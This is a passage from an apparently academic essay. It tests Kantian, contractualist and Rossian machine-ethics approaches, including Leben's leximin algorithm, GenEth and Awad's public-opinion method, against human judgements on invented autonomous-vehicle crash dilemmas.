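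That reply is convincing because it gives a reason, independent of the verdict, for thinking that the first maxim misdescribes what the man is doing. It would be less convincing if Kantians revised the maxim only when they disliked the answer. Sanwoolu, a philosopher who recommends the universal law formula as a guide for aligning AI, lists as one of two main objections that Kant's universalism cannot tell us how to form maxims. A researcher can limit the problem by having Kantians write the maxims and case descriptions before anyone collects the human answers, and by using the same wording rules in every case. If the verdicts on Cases A and D still differed from what people said, anyone who blamed the encoding would have to find a specific mistake in it.

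On Wright's view, by contrast, a mismatch with public opinion needs no excuse. Most respondents to the Moral Machine survey wanted the car to kill one person to spare five, but most also favoured saving people of higher status over those of lower status. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* calls such findings largely irrelevant to what a car should do, because the law has to protect everyone's equal freedom whatever the majority prefers. A government could still learn from a low agreement rate that its citizens will resent the rule it has chosen.

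## Deriving and testing verdicts from contractualism

A programmer who wants a car to follow contractualist principles has to work out beforehand what the people at risk would have agreed to, since they cannot negotiate in the moment before a crash. That means deciding who takes part in the imagined agreement, what they know and how they choose. Rawls, Scanlon and the economist John Harsanyi answered these questions differently, and their answers do not all lead to the same verdict in Case C, where swerving would rescue one person from grave danger but put five others in almost as much danger.

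### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's version into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He adopted Rawls's assumption that self-interested people who did not know their own position would use *maximin*, which means making the worst outcome as good as possible. With a rule for breaking ties, the procedure has four steps:

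1. For each option, estimate every affected person's chance of survival.
2. Find the lowest chance under each option.
3. Choose the option whose lowest chance is higher.
4. If the lowest chances are equal, compare the next lowest, and carry on until the options differ.

The last step turns maximin into *leximin*. The table applies leximin to the five invented cases and lists the survival chances from lowest to highest. For Case D, we assume that the bystander dies if the car swerves.

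| Case | Chances if the car stays | Chances if it swerves | Where they first differ | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Second lowest | Swerve |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Second lowest | Swerve |
| C | 0.10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 1 | Lowest | Swerve |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Second lowest | Swerve |
| E | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Nowhere | Tie |

Maximin by itself would decide only Case C, because in the other four cases somebody is certain to die whichever way the car goes. Even leximin does not decide Case E, so the programmer would have to add a coin toss or a further consideration, such as who broke the traffic rule. This conflicts with Leben's (2019) claim in *Ethics for Robots* that maximin can produce a unique decision in even the hardest dilemmas.

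Leximin gives the same verdict as the count rule in every case except C. If everyone affected either certainly lives or certainly dies, each option's survival chances, listed from lowest to highest, are a row of zeros followed by ones. Two such rows first differ where one runs out of zeros, and leximin selects the option whose row does so first, which is the one with fewer deaths. The two rules therefore have identical agreement rates in any survey where every outcome is certain, so such a survey cannot show whether respondents care especially about the worst-off person or just count deaths.

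The Kantian encodings are easier to tell apart from Leben's. In Case D, both readings of the humanity formula forbid using the bystander's body to stop the car. Leximin requires it because the algorithm's only input is survival chances.

### Small gains for the worst-off person

Keeling (2018) opposed the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He cites an article by Alastair Norcross comparing headaches with human lives, part of a long debate about whether many small harms can outweigh one large one. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh a death might still want to add up harms that are nearly equal. Leben's algorithm never does this, so in Case C it gives five people an 89% risk of death to spare one person a 90% risk.

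Rawls's own defence of playing safe doesn't fit Case C well. In *A Theory of Justice* he recommended maximin for situations in which people cannot reliably estimate probabilities, the safe choice guarantees them an acceptable minimum, and the other choices could have intolerable outcomes. It is debatable whether people behind the veil can estimate probabilities in Case C, since they know the chance of survival in each position but perhaps not how likely they are to occupy it. But the second condition is not met, because an 11% chance of survival is not an acceptable minimum.

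In practice, a car is also unlikely to estimate a person's chance of survival to within one percentage point, so the outcome for all six people would depend on noise in its sensors. If the estimate for one of the five fell from 11% to 9%, leximin would switch from swerving to staying, and the expected number of deaths would drop from about 4.5 to 0.9.

A programmer could try treating differences of up to five percentage points as ties. In Case C the car would then compare the next-lowest chances, 1 against 0.11, and stay in its lane. But with three options, this rule can rank each one below another. Suppose that two people have survival chances of 10% and 90% if the car brakes, 14% and 60% if it goes left, and 18% and 30% if it goes right. Braking beats going left, because the lowest chances are within five points and 90% is more than 60%. Going left beats going right for the same reason.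 Yet going right beats braking, because its lowest chance is eight points higher. Such a cycle is close to the inconsistency that Anderson and colleagues wanted a usable theory to avoid.

*Ethics for Robots*, published after Keeling's paper, supports maximin with an argument about what morality is for. Leben holds that moral intuitions evolved to enforce cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that moral theories attempt to solve the same problem more generally. He argues that maximin solves it best and that rival principles often produce uncooperative results. He also doesn't want machines to learn morality by copying people, who favour relatives and familiar faces and have approved of slavery and genocide. If a survey found that most people would stay in Case C, Leben could therefore reply that their intuitions are not the standard.

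That reply doesn't meet the objection, because one can object to swerving in Case C without relying on anyone's intuitions. Leben's test is what self-interested people would agree to. If they were equally likely to be any of the six people, each would face a 15% risk of death from staying and a 74% risk from swerving. A defender of maximin might say that the lone pedestrian would refuse to cooperate with a rule that abandons him, but each of the other five has almost as strong a reason to refuse the opposite rule. To defend swerving, Leben would need to explain why a difference of one percentage point between the pedestrian's risk and theirs should decide whose refusal counts.

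### An equal chance of being anyone

The 15% and 74% figures come from Harsanyi's version of the veil. As Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, describe it, people behind this veil maximise their expected utility, and because they cannot favour themselves they end up choosing whatever gives the highest average utility. If survival is all that matters, and person *i* has a survival chance of *s*ᵢ, the chance of surviving for someone who might be any of *n* people is

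(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* = 1 − (expected deaths / *n*).

In Cases A, B and D, swerving raises this chance from one in three to two in three. In Case C the chance is 85% if the car stays and 26% if it swerves, and in Case E it is 50% either way. Since *n* doesn't change between the options, the formula always ranks them as the count rule does. So a purely self-interested person who doesn't know who he is can arrive at the count rule.

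In these cases the only outcomes are living and dying, so anyone who would rather live, and who follows expected utility theory, will prefer the larger chance of living however cautious he is. Caution can lead a person to side with Rawls when the outcomes are sums of money. An extra thousand pounds matters less to someone who is already rich, so a person may accept a lower average to avoid being poor.

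To defend maximin in Case C, a Rawlsian has to deny that people behind the veil may treat the six positions as equally likely. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's principles partly to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, as distinct from risk. That could explain why somebody refuses to assign each position a probability of one in six. It is harder to see why a programmer should refuse, since the car's estimates give the exact number of people in each position.

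Harsanyi's method has the weakness that led Anderson and colleagues to abandon Jeremy, their utilitarian program. It would allow the car to kill one person to save others regardless of how it did so, and in Case D it requires the car to use the bystander's body. Anyone who thinks the bystander has a special objection to being used this way must include that objection in the utilities, and the result would then no longer match the count rule.

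### Experiments behind the veil

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. People who first considered a problem from behind a veil of ignorance made more utilitarian choices afterwards. The problems were a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a choice between donating real money to a more or a less effective charity, and a question about how the law should treat autonomous vehicles. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring on an earlier answer, reasoning about probabilities and taking someone else's perspective do not explain the effect.

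The vehicle dilemma involved one passenger and nine pedestrians. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the ten, so they would have a nine in ten chance of living if the law made the car swerve and a one in ten chance if it made the car stay on course. They had to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". They then considered whether the law should require the car to save the larger number.

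An earlier conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), described this kind of result as contrary to the Rawlsian account. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) argues that the findings further support consequentialist ethics. The vehicle dilemma cannot support one theory over the other, because every death in it is certain. Leximin therefore also requires the car to swerve, and Leben's algorithm would have predicted the utilitarian answer. Participants were also told their odds, which Harsanyi's veil allows but Rawls's does not.

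Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that the task encourages selfishness. Swerving was the utilitarian option but also gave participants a better chance of surviving, so those who chose it might only have been protecting themselves. In their version, a participant is equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. If swerving kills the passenger and staying on course kills the pedestrians, the participant has an even chance of dying either way and no selfish reason to prefer either option.

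Martin and colleagues report that this made people more likely to call the utilitarian car moral and more willing to buy one. It also removed an inconsistency found in an earlier study, where people approved of utilitarian cars but wanted to own cars that protected their passengers. This is better evidence that people care about the number of deaths for its own sake. The design departs from Harsanyi's veil, however, because it gives a single passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.

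The veil has also changed judgements outside traffic dilemmas. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people who should get a scarce ventilator if they did not know whether they were younger or older. The veil shifted preferences towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. A second study with 1,276 people replicated the result. Here too, the choice fits more than one theory. Saving the younger patient usually saves more years of life, but it also helps the person who would otherwise have had the shorter life, which a leximin rule applied to whole lifetimes would recommend.

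Bruno and colleagues used a dilemma in which the two rules do disagree. A car with one passenger approaches three pedestrians, one of whom is just outside its path. Participants chose among three sets of survival chances without seeing the names of the rules behind them. In one condition, which the researchers based on Rawls's veil, the chances had no labels. In the other, based on Harsanyi's, participants could see which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian. Participants did not know which person they would be in either condition.

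| | Protect the passenger | Save the most people | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 99% | 1% | 42% |
| Pedestrians' chances of survival | 1%, 1%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 38%, 38%, 90% |
| Expected survivors | 2.00 | 2.98 | 2.08 |
| Study 1, no labels | 3.8% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Study 1, labels | 6.3% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Study 2, no labels | 3.3% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Study 2, labels | 4.6% | 38.4% | 57.0% |

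The first study had 239 Italian participants. Bruno and colleagues expected maximin to be more popular behind Rawls's veil, but it was more popular behind Harsanyi's. Everyone saw the unlabelled version first, so the order might have influenced the answers. The second study varied the order, and the difference between the veils was no longer statistically significant. This study had only 76 participants, recruited through social networks and institutional channels, who each answered two dilemmas per veil. These results give little reason to think the two veils lead people to different rules.

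The support for maximin is more striking because maximin saves far fewer people on average. Bruno and colleagues describe its expected utility as just below that of the utilitarian option, but the survival chances add up to 2.08 expected survivors under maximin and 2.98 under the utilitarian option. For someone equally likely to be any of the four people, choosing maximin lowers the chance of survival from about 75% to 52%. A third to more than half of the answers still favoured it, so Harsanyi's theory describes many of these participants badly.

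They may not have been following Rawls, however. Maximin raised the lowest chance from 1% to 38%, and some participants may simply have wanted nobody to face near-certain death. In Case C the lowest chance rises by only one point, and about 3.6 expected lives are lost instead of 0.9. Leximin favours raising the lowest chance whether the gain is one point or 37. A study that varied the gain while keeping the loss of life constant could show whether people also disregard its size, and I expect most do not.

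Knowing one's own role made a larger difference than the type of veil. When the first study assigned roles, 72.3% of participants told to imagine being a pedestrian in the car's path chose to save the most people, compared with 27.5% of those told to imagine being the passenger. Passengers most often chose maximin (44.2%), which gave them a 42% chance of survival, compared with 1% under the utilitarian option. A researcher who asked only passengers could therefore mistake self-protection for support for Rawls's theory.

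### Comparing complaints without a veil

Scanlon's version has no veil of ignorance, so a program based on it would have to compare individual objections. A simple version would measure the strength of a person's objection to an option by how much lower their chance of survival is than under the other option. It would then choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

In Case C this rule agrees with leximin, since a loss of 90 percentage points outweighs a loss of 89. But the two can differ even when only two people are involved. Suppose if the car stays, P has a 10% chance of survival and Q has 90%, and if it swerves, P has 15% and Q has 20%. Leximin favours swerving because that raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 15%. But P loses only five points if the car stays, and Q loses 70 if it swerves, so on Scanlon's approach Q seems to have the stronger complaint. A researcher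 who tests leximin and labels it "contractualist" has therefore tested only one branch of the theory.

In Case A everyone stands to lose his life, so each person's complaint is the same. Scanlon argues for saving the larger number in such ties. If the car treated a choice between two people and one like a choice between one and one, the additional person could object that his life had made no difference to the decision. This argument compares individuals' complaints without adding them up. It also fits what most people think about rescues. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, the overwhelming majority sent a lifeboat to five people instead of one, although some egalitarian philosophers recommend tossing a coin.

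Swerving in Case A kills someone who was not in danger, though, whereas sending a lifeboat to five people doesn't kill the sixth. If that gives him a stronger complaint than the other two have, there is no tie to break. There is no tie in Case C either, because the complaints differ by one point. A programmer could count complaints of nearly equal strength as tied, but would then face the problem of circular preferences described above.

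Survival chances are also too narrow a measure for Scanlon. The bystander in Case D might object to being used, although Scanlon thinks it permissible to turn the trolley in the similar Loop case. In Case E, the pedestrian crossing against the light has a weaker complaint if he had a fair opportunity to avoid the danger. In Case B, the passenger benefits from the journey, which could weaken his complaint, but he may also have been promised protection. A program would need a list of such considerations and a numerical weight for each. Scanlon's theory doesn't specify these weights, so someone would have to obtain them from philosophers or the public, much as someone must weigh the duties for a program based on Ross.

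Another decision is whether to judge principles or individual choices. Scanlon's test applies to principles, each of which covers many crashes. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI from behind the veil instead of judging case by case, and notes that the public can understand and evaluate principles more easily than large collections of individual choices.

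In Case C, everyone has reason to prefer staying to swerving if they assess the principle before they know which crashes they will be in, and each is equally likely to be in any position. Each person's complaint against staying is then no stronger than their complaint against swerving, so Scanlon's approach gives the same verdict as Harsanyi's. If the program instead compares complaints at the moment of the crash, it swerves. The assumption of equal chances is doubtful for some principles. Someone who never travels by car could reject a principle that protects passengers at pedestrians' expense, because they would bear its risks without benefiting from the protection.

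### Whether people imagine an agreement

Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Nick Chater and colleagues proposed in *When rules are over-ruled* (2024) that people sometimes decide whether a rule may be broken by *virtual bargaining*, in which they imagine what the people concerned would agree to if they could negotiate. The proposal belongs to the same line of research as the experiments on universalising. People could also reach contractualist verdicts without thinking about agreement.

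*Resource-rational contractualism* is a broader theory from the same group, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to machines. According to the theory, agreement sets the standard, but working out an agreement takes time and effort, so it makes sense to use easier methods, such as following a familiar rule, when these come close enough to what people would have agreed.

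An experiment on virtual bargaining has to separate the effect of hypothetical agreement on people's judgements from the effects of rules and outcomes. For example, a driver might block a neighbour's empty driveway for five minutes while helping a disabled passenger indoors. In one version the neighbour regularly asks for the same favour, and in another he has always refused to give or accept favours. The rule against blocking driveways and the inconvenience are the same in both. If people are more willing to excuse the driver in the first version, they are probably taking into account what the neighbour would have agreed to.

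The crash cases are less suitable for identifying people who judge by virtual bargaining. In Case A, the two pedestrians in the lane would want the car to swerve and the third would want it to stay. If they bargained knowing their positions, they would reach no agreement, because nothing the two could offer the third would make up for his life. If they bargained before knowing their positions, they would agree that the car should swerve, but the count rule gives the same verdict.

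Case B is easier to adapt. The passenger could be asleep, and in one version the two pedestrians could be her children. The deaths and the traffic rules would be the same, but she would be much more likely to agree to hitting the wall. If respondents then favoured swerving more often, the reason could be that they imagined her agreeing, or that they think parents have a duty to protect their children. Another version, in which she would refuse to be sacrificed even for her children, would help to separate these explanations.

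Resource-rational contractualism also makes agreement rates harder to interpret. A person who follows the course-keeping rule in one crash and counts deaths in the next could be using two shortcuts to the same imagined agreement. The theory could fit almost any pattern of answers unless researchers testing it on crashes predict, before collecting the data, which shortcut people will use in which case.

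## Deriving and testing verdicts from prima facie duties

Ross gave no formula for resolving conflicts between duties, so the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have programs learn one from cases on which ethicists agree. Researchers therefore use human judgement both to train the programs and as the standard for testing them.

### Four patients who refuse treatment

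Anderson and colleagues followed their utilitarian program, Jeremy, with MedEthEx, which handles a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a healthcare worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses the duties not to harm the patient, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. The last duty comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics and isn't on Ross's list.

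An ethicist rates how far each act satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from +2 to −2. Subtracting the ratings of the worse act from those of the better one gives a row of differences. MedEthEx learned from four such rows:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better act | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
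| A drug that would ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a weight and adding up the results cannot express how the duties are related, and the four rows show why. Let *h*, *b* and *r* be the weights for avoiding harm, for benefit and for respecting autonomy. The first row requires 3*r* > 4(*h* + *b*), and the third requires *h* + *b* > *r*. Together they imply 3*r* > 4*r*, so *r* would have to be negative, but the second and fourth rows require it to be positive. This contradiction depends on the rating scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 for autonomy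 instead of 2, the weights *h* = 1, *b* = 0.75 and *r* = 1 would reproduce all four answers.

MedEthEx instead learned a set of alternative conditions, which together mean that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that this principle also covers the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. They see it as support for Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. But the program learned this ranking from its training answers. On the ethicist's ratings, the second and third patients differ only in that accepting the third's refusal would harm him.

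### How GenEth represents a dilemma

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales in advance. Its successor, GenEth, builds them up in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate GenEth with a car that must decide whether to take control from its human driver. The example uses five duties, always listed in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

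GenEth represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the better action's list minus the worse action's list. In one case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, and the ethicist says the car should leave the driver in control. In another, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over.

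| | Changing lanes to avoid an object | Drifting out of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Car takes control | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Driver keeps control | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Better action | Driver keeps control | Car takes control |
| Difference | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |

A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which gives lower bounds for the differences. If Δ*d*ᵢ is the difference for duty *i* and *v*ᵢⱼ is the lower bound for that duty in clause *j*, then action *a*₁ is preferable to *a*₂ when

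(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙₘ).

GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules true of every positive example and of no negative one. The cases are the positive examples, and the program makes a negative example from each by reversing the signs. It then proceeds as follows:

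1. Set every bound in a clause to its lowest possible value, so that the clause is true of every example.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause is true of no negative example.
3. If some positive examples no longer satisfy any clause, start another clause and repeat.

From the lane-changing case alone, GenEth learns that an action is preferable if Δautonomy ≥ −1. This rule fails for the drifting driver, because it would leave him in control. With both cases, the program learns "Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or Δlane ≥ 1". After four more cases, including one of a driver speeding to a hospital, the principle has five clauses:

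- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision ≥ 1
- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

Here Δharm is the difference for the duty to prevent imminent harm, so a higher number is better. The fourth clause lets the car restrain a speeding driver, but not one who is trying to save a life.

The first clause is much too broad. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car took control and stayed in its lane, it would score two points better on lane-keeping and perhaps four points worse on harm. Taking control is then preferable under the first clause, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third. GenEth treats two actions as equal when each is preferable to the other, so a car that followed this principle could take the wheel and hit the child. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot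 cover everything a driving system might do. Adding this case would force the program to correct the clause, but someone has to think of it first.

*GENETH*, a companion paper by Anderson and Anderson, explains where new duties come from. In its example, a system reminds patients to take medication and may notify an overseer. When the drug offers only a small benefit, the system should not notify anyone if the patient refuses, but it should if the patient doesn't respond at all. The two cases had identical ratings but opposite answers, so the program reported a contradiction. The ethicist can then change one of the answers, widen a rating scale or name another relevant feature. Here the ethicist pointed out that the silent patient was not interacting with the system, and the program added a duty to maximise interaction.

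### A principle for the five crash cases

The same form can be applied by hand to the invented crash cases. Suppose that most respondents choose to swerve in Cases A and B and to stay in Cases C and D. (For Case D, this reverses the narrow majority imagined earlier.) Two duties are enough to fit these answers. The first is to minimise deaths, and an option's rating on this duty is the negative of its expected number of deaths, rounded to a whole number. The second is not to use a person's body to stop the car, and an option's rating on this duty is −1 if it does so and 0 otherwise.

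| Case | Majority's choice | Δdeaths | Δuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swerve | −1 − (−2) = 1 | 0 |
| B | Swerve | −1 − (−2) = 1 | 0 |
| C | Stay | −1 − (−4) = 3 | 0 |
| D | Stay | −2 − (−1) = −1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| E | Stay | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 0 |

The following principle reproduces the majority's choice in the first four cases and never favours the option they rejected:

(Δdeaths ≥ 1 and Δuse ≥ 0) or Δuse ≥ 1.

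Under this principle, the car should take the option with fewer deaths unless that option uses somebody's body, and it should always prefer an option that avoids using somebody's body. In Case E both differences are zero, so neither clause is true of either option and the principle does not favour either. If the majority chooses to stay in Case E, GenEth would not accept the answer as entered, because staying does no better than swerving on any duty, and would prompt for a new feature.

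One candidate is a duty to people who keep the traffic rules. An option rates +1 if it spares a rule-keeper at a rule-breaker's expense, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nobody has broken a rule. Staying in Case E then scores two points better than swerving, and the ratings for the other cases are all zero. A third clause completes the principle:

Δdeaths ≥ 0 and Δuse ≥ 0 and Δrules ≥ 1.

The principle now matches all five majorities, but many other principles would too. For example, a duty not to endanger people who were safe could replace the duty to rule-keepers in the third clause. To tell the two versions apart, researchers would have to ask about a pedestrian who crosses on green. The duty to rule-keepers would give no verdict in that case, while the duty not to endanger safe people would keep the car in its lane. The second clause is also absolute, so it forbids the car to use one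 person even to save a thousand. Ross would allow an exception at some point, but the five answers don't show where.

### The Ethical Turing Test

GenEth produced a principle for each of four areas: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson ran what they called an Ethical Turing Test, in which they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the program's. The ethicists matched the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and most did on the other 11.

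One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without those answers, the rate falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The other four each agreed with the program on 21 to 25 questions.

About 60% of the questions were training cases, whose answers the program had learned. In assisted driving, only two of the eight questions were new, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and one about a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay. Outside ethicists' answers to the training questions show whether the consensus that the program learned from extends beyond the project, but only the 11 new questions test whether the program generalises. The overall agreement rate doesn't reveal the rate on those new questions, which could be anywhere from 61% (27 of 44 answers), if all 17 mismatches fell on them, to 100%, if none did.

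A mismatch could also have more than one cause. The ethicists read a description in words, while the program worked from numerical ratings of the same situation. An ethicist who rated the harm differently might disagree with the program's answer while accepting its principle. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve the result. This would be reasonable if the wording had been confusing, but it could also steer respondents towards the features that the program uses, which would raise agreement without improving the principle.

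The choice of subject also favours high agreement. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and they trained GenEth only on cases with a consensus. The most disputed questions in the test concerned refused treatment, where they think such a system is less likely to operate. Keeping machines away from disputed decisions is a sensible policy, but it means that the 88% agreement cannot be extended to crash dilemmas, where disagreement is normal.

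LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* that attempts to measure whether a system "is" ethical fail, and they recommend talking about values instead. In those terms, the Ethical Turing Test measured how well four principles reflected the values of five ethicists.

### Learning principles from the public

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose using the public's preferences as a tie-breaker when experts cannot agree. They describe how a German ethics commission on automated vehicles prohibited programming cars to offset victims against one another, then immediately wrote that programming them to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In their procedure, experts choose the features that may count, researchers build vignettes (short described or pictured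 cases) in which those features conflict, members of the public answer, and a program learns a principle from the answers.

The demonstration uses 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. In each, a car must hit either one person or two. One side is male and the other female, and one side is crossing legally and the other illegally. To spare the side crossing legally, the car must swerve in some dilemmas and stay on course in others. Eight dilemmas involve only adults, and the other eight only children.

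Six duties count the persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people that each action spares. Negative numbers count those it sacrifices or, for the legality duty, the law-breakers it spares. In one dilemma, continuing kills two men who are crossing legally, and swerving kills one woman who is crossing illegally. Continuing rates (1, 1, 1, −1, −2, 0) and swerving rates (2, −1, 2, 2, 2, 0). If people prefer swerving, the case is the swerving ratings minus the continuing ratings, or (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0).

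The data comprised about 15,500 responses from about 1,200 people, with 400 to 1,800 responses per dilemma. Awad and colleagues gave the program only the majority's answer to each dilemma. The majority spared the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, although in eight this meant killing two people to save one. The count rule therefore matches the majority in only 8 of the 16, and the course-keeping rule also matches it in 8.

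These results suggest that my hand-written principle would need changing to match this public's judgements. It would let the car kill one rule-keeper to save two rule-breakers, because its third clause applies only when the number of deaths is no higher. But the 16 dilemmas never set more than two lives against one, so they don't show how many law-breakers the majority would have sacrificed. Awad and colleagues also warn that results from this special subset may not match those of the full survey, and say that a nationally representative sample would be better.

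From the 16 majority answers, the program learned two clauses:

- Δfemale ≥ −3, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1
- Δlegal ≥ −2, Δmale ≥ 2 and Δyoung ≥ −1

The condition "Δlegal ≥ −2" alone would have reproduced all 16 answers, because the option that the majority preferred always scores three points better on legality than the one it rejected. The conditions on gender and age are by-products of the way the program searches, but the one on age can decide new cases. Suppose the car must hit either a man or a boy, both crossing legally. Sparing the boy gives a difference of +2 for young people, which satisfies the first clause. Sparing the man gives −2, which satisfies neither clause. The rule therefore requires the car to kill the man, although none of the 16 dilemmas asked anyone to choose between an adult and a child. The German guidelines that Awad and colleagues discuss strictly prohibit distinctions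 based on age or gender.

Awad and colleagues say that such broad clauses are more useful for guiding a machine, but that a narrower principle may state the public's policy more clearly. To find a narrower principle, they use a second algorithm, Find-S, which starts with the highest possible bounds and lowers them only as far as the positive cases require. However, their worked table uses answers from an invented policy they had used to illustrate the method ("Spare legal adults and most children"), not the public's answers. The resulting clause is also true of the rejected option in the dilemma with two men and one woman, although their method was supposed to prevent this.

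Applying Find-S by hand to the public's majorities gives a better result:

Δpersons ≥ −1 and Δadults ≥ −1 and Δlegal ≥ 3 and Δyoung ≥ −1.

This principle approves an option that protects law-abiding people much better, provided that it leads to at most one extra death. It reproduces all 16 majority answers and, unlike the broader principle, yields no verdict on the man and the boy.

Majority voting discards information about how divided people were, so a dilemma that split respondents 51% to 49% influences the principle as much as one that split them 95% to 5%. A principle could therefore match all 16 majorities and still disagree with nearly half of the individual responses. Awad and colleagues chose the majority rule because it is simple and works well with two options, but they accept that another rule may be fairer in some situations. They want experts to control the list of features,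 partly to guard against the tyranny of the majority. Expert control would not have prevented the problem with the man and the boy, however, because age was on the approved list for the demonstration.

### Whether the agreement is built in

GenEth keeps learning until its principle reproduces every training answer, so perfect agreement on those cases is guaranteed and shows only that the ethicist's ratings and answers are consistent. One could therefore object that comparing such a system with human judgement is circular. Followers of Ross accept fitting a theory to considered convictions, but even they cannot use the same convictions to confirm the theory independently.

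The usual way to check the principle is to test it on cases the program did not see during training. The Ethical Turing Test did this on a small scale by including new questions. Awad and colleagues used all 16 dilemmas for training. They then applied the principle to a new situation with three possible actions. Its verdict was to spare one law-abiding woman by killing two law-breakers, but they did not ask anyone whether that verdict was right.

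Held-out cases are a strong test only if they differ from the training cases in ways that matter. A question about a driver slightly over the speed limit differs only mildly from the training case of a driver far over it. The case of the child in the road would have been a stronger test, because it creates a conflict between two duties that had not conflicted before.

A second answer is that people can read the principle. Anderson and Anderson point out that users can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it and cite those cases to justify an action. A neural network trained on the same answers might agree with people just as often without making this possible. Readability does help, since anyone can find the faults in the driving principle and the age condition in the public's principle by hand. But a readable principle can still be faulty, as both of these published principles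 were, even though they fit their training data perfectly.

Neither answer deals with the ethicist's freedom to add duties. Whenever two cases have the same ratings and opposite answers, the ethicist can name a feature that distinguishes them, as with the silent patient. Sometimes the feature is plainly relevant, but an inventive ethicist could accommodate almost any set of answers this way, including prejudiced ones, and the program cannot check whether the distinction is morally relevant or just an excuse. To guard against this, researchers could fix the duties, scales and ratings before they see the answers to the held-out cases. A failure on Case E would then count against the principle, and any new duty would have to be tested on new cases.

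### Tests based on imitation

The Ethical Turing Test measures agreement, whereas Alan Turing's original test measures whether a questioner who converses with a person and a machine can tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, whom Anderson and Anderson credit as their inspiration, adapted Turing's test in a 2000 paper. In their *moral Turing test*, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if questioners cannot identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because nobody has to decide which moral theory is correct.

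A machine can pass such a test while agreeing with people less often than a machine that fails it. In Case A, 80 of the 100 invented respondents chose to swerve. A machine that always swerves matches a randomly chosen respondent 80% of the time, but over many trials it can be told apart from people because its choice never varies. A machine that swerves at random in 80% of trials matches only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), yet its choices over many trials look exactly like those of people drawn from the population.

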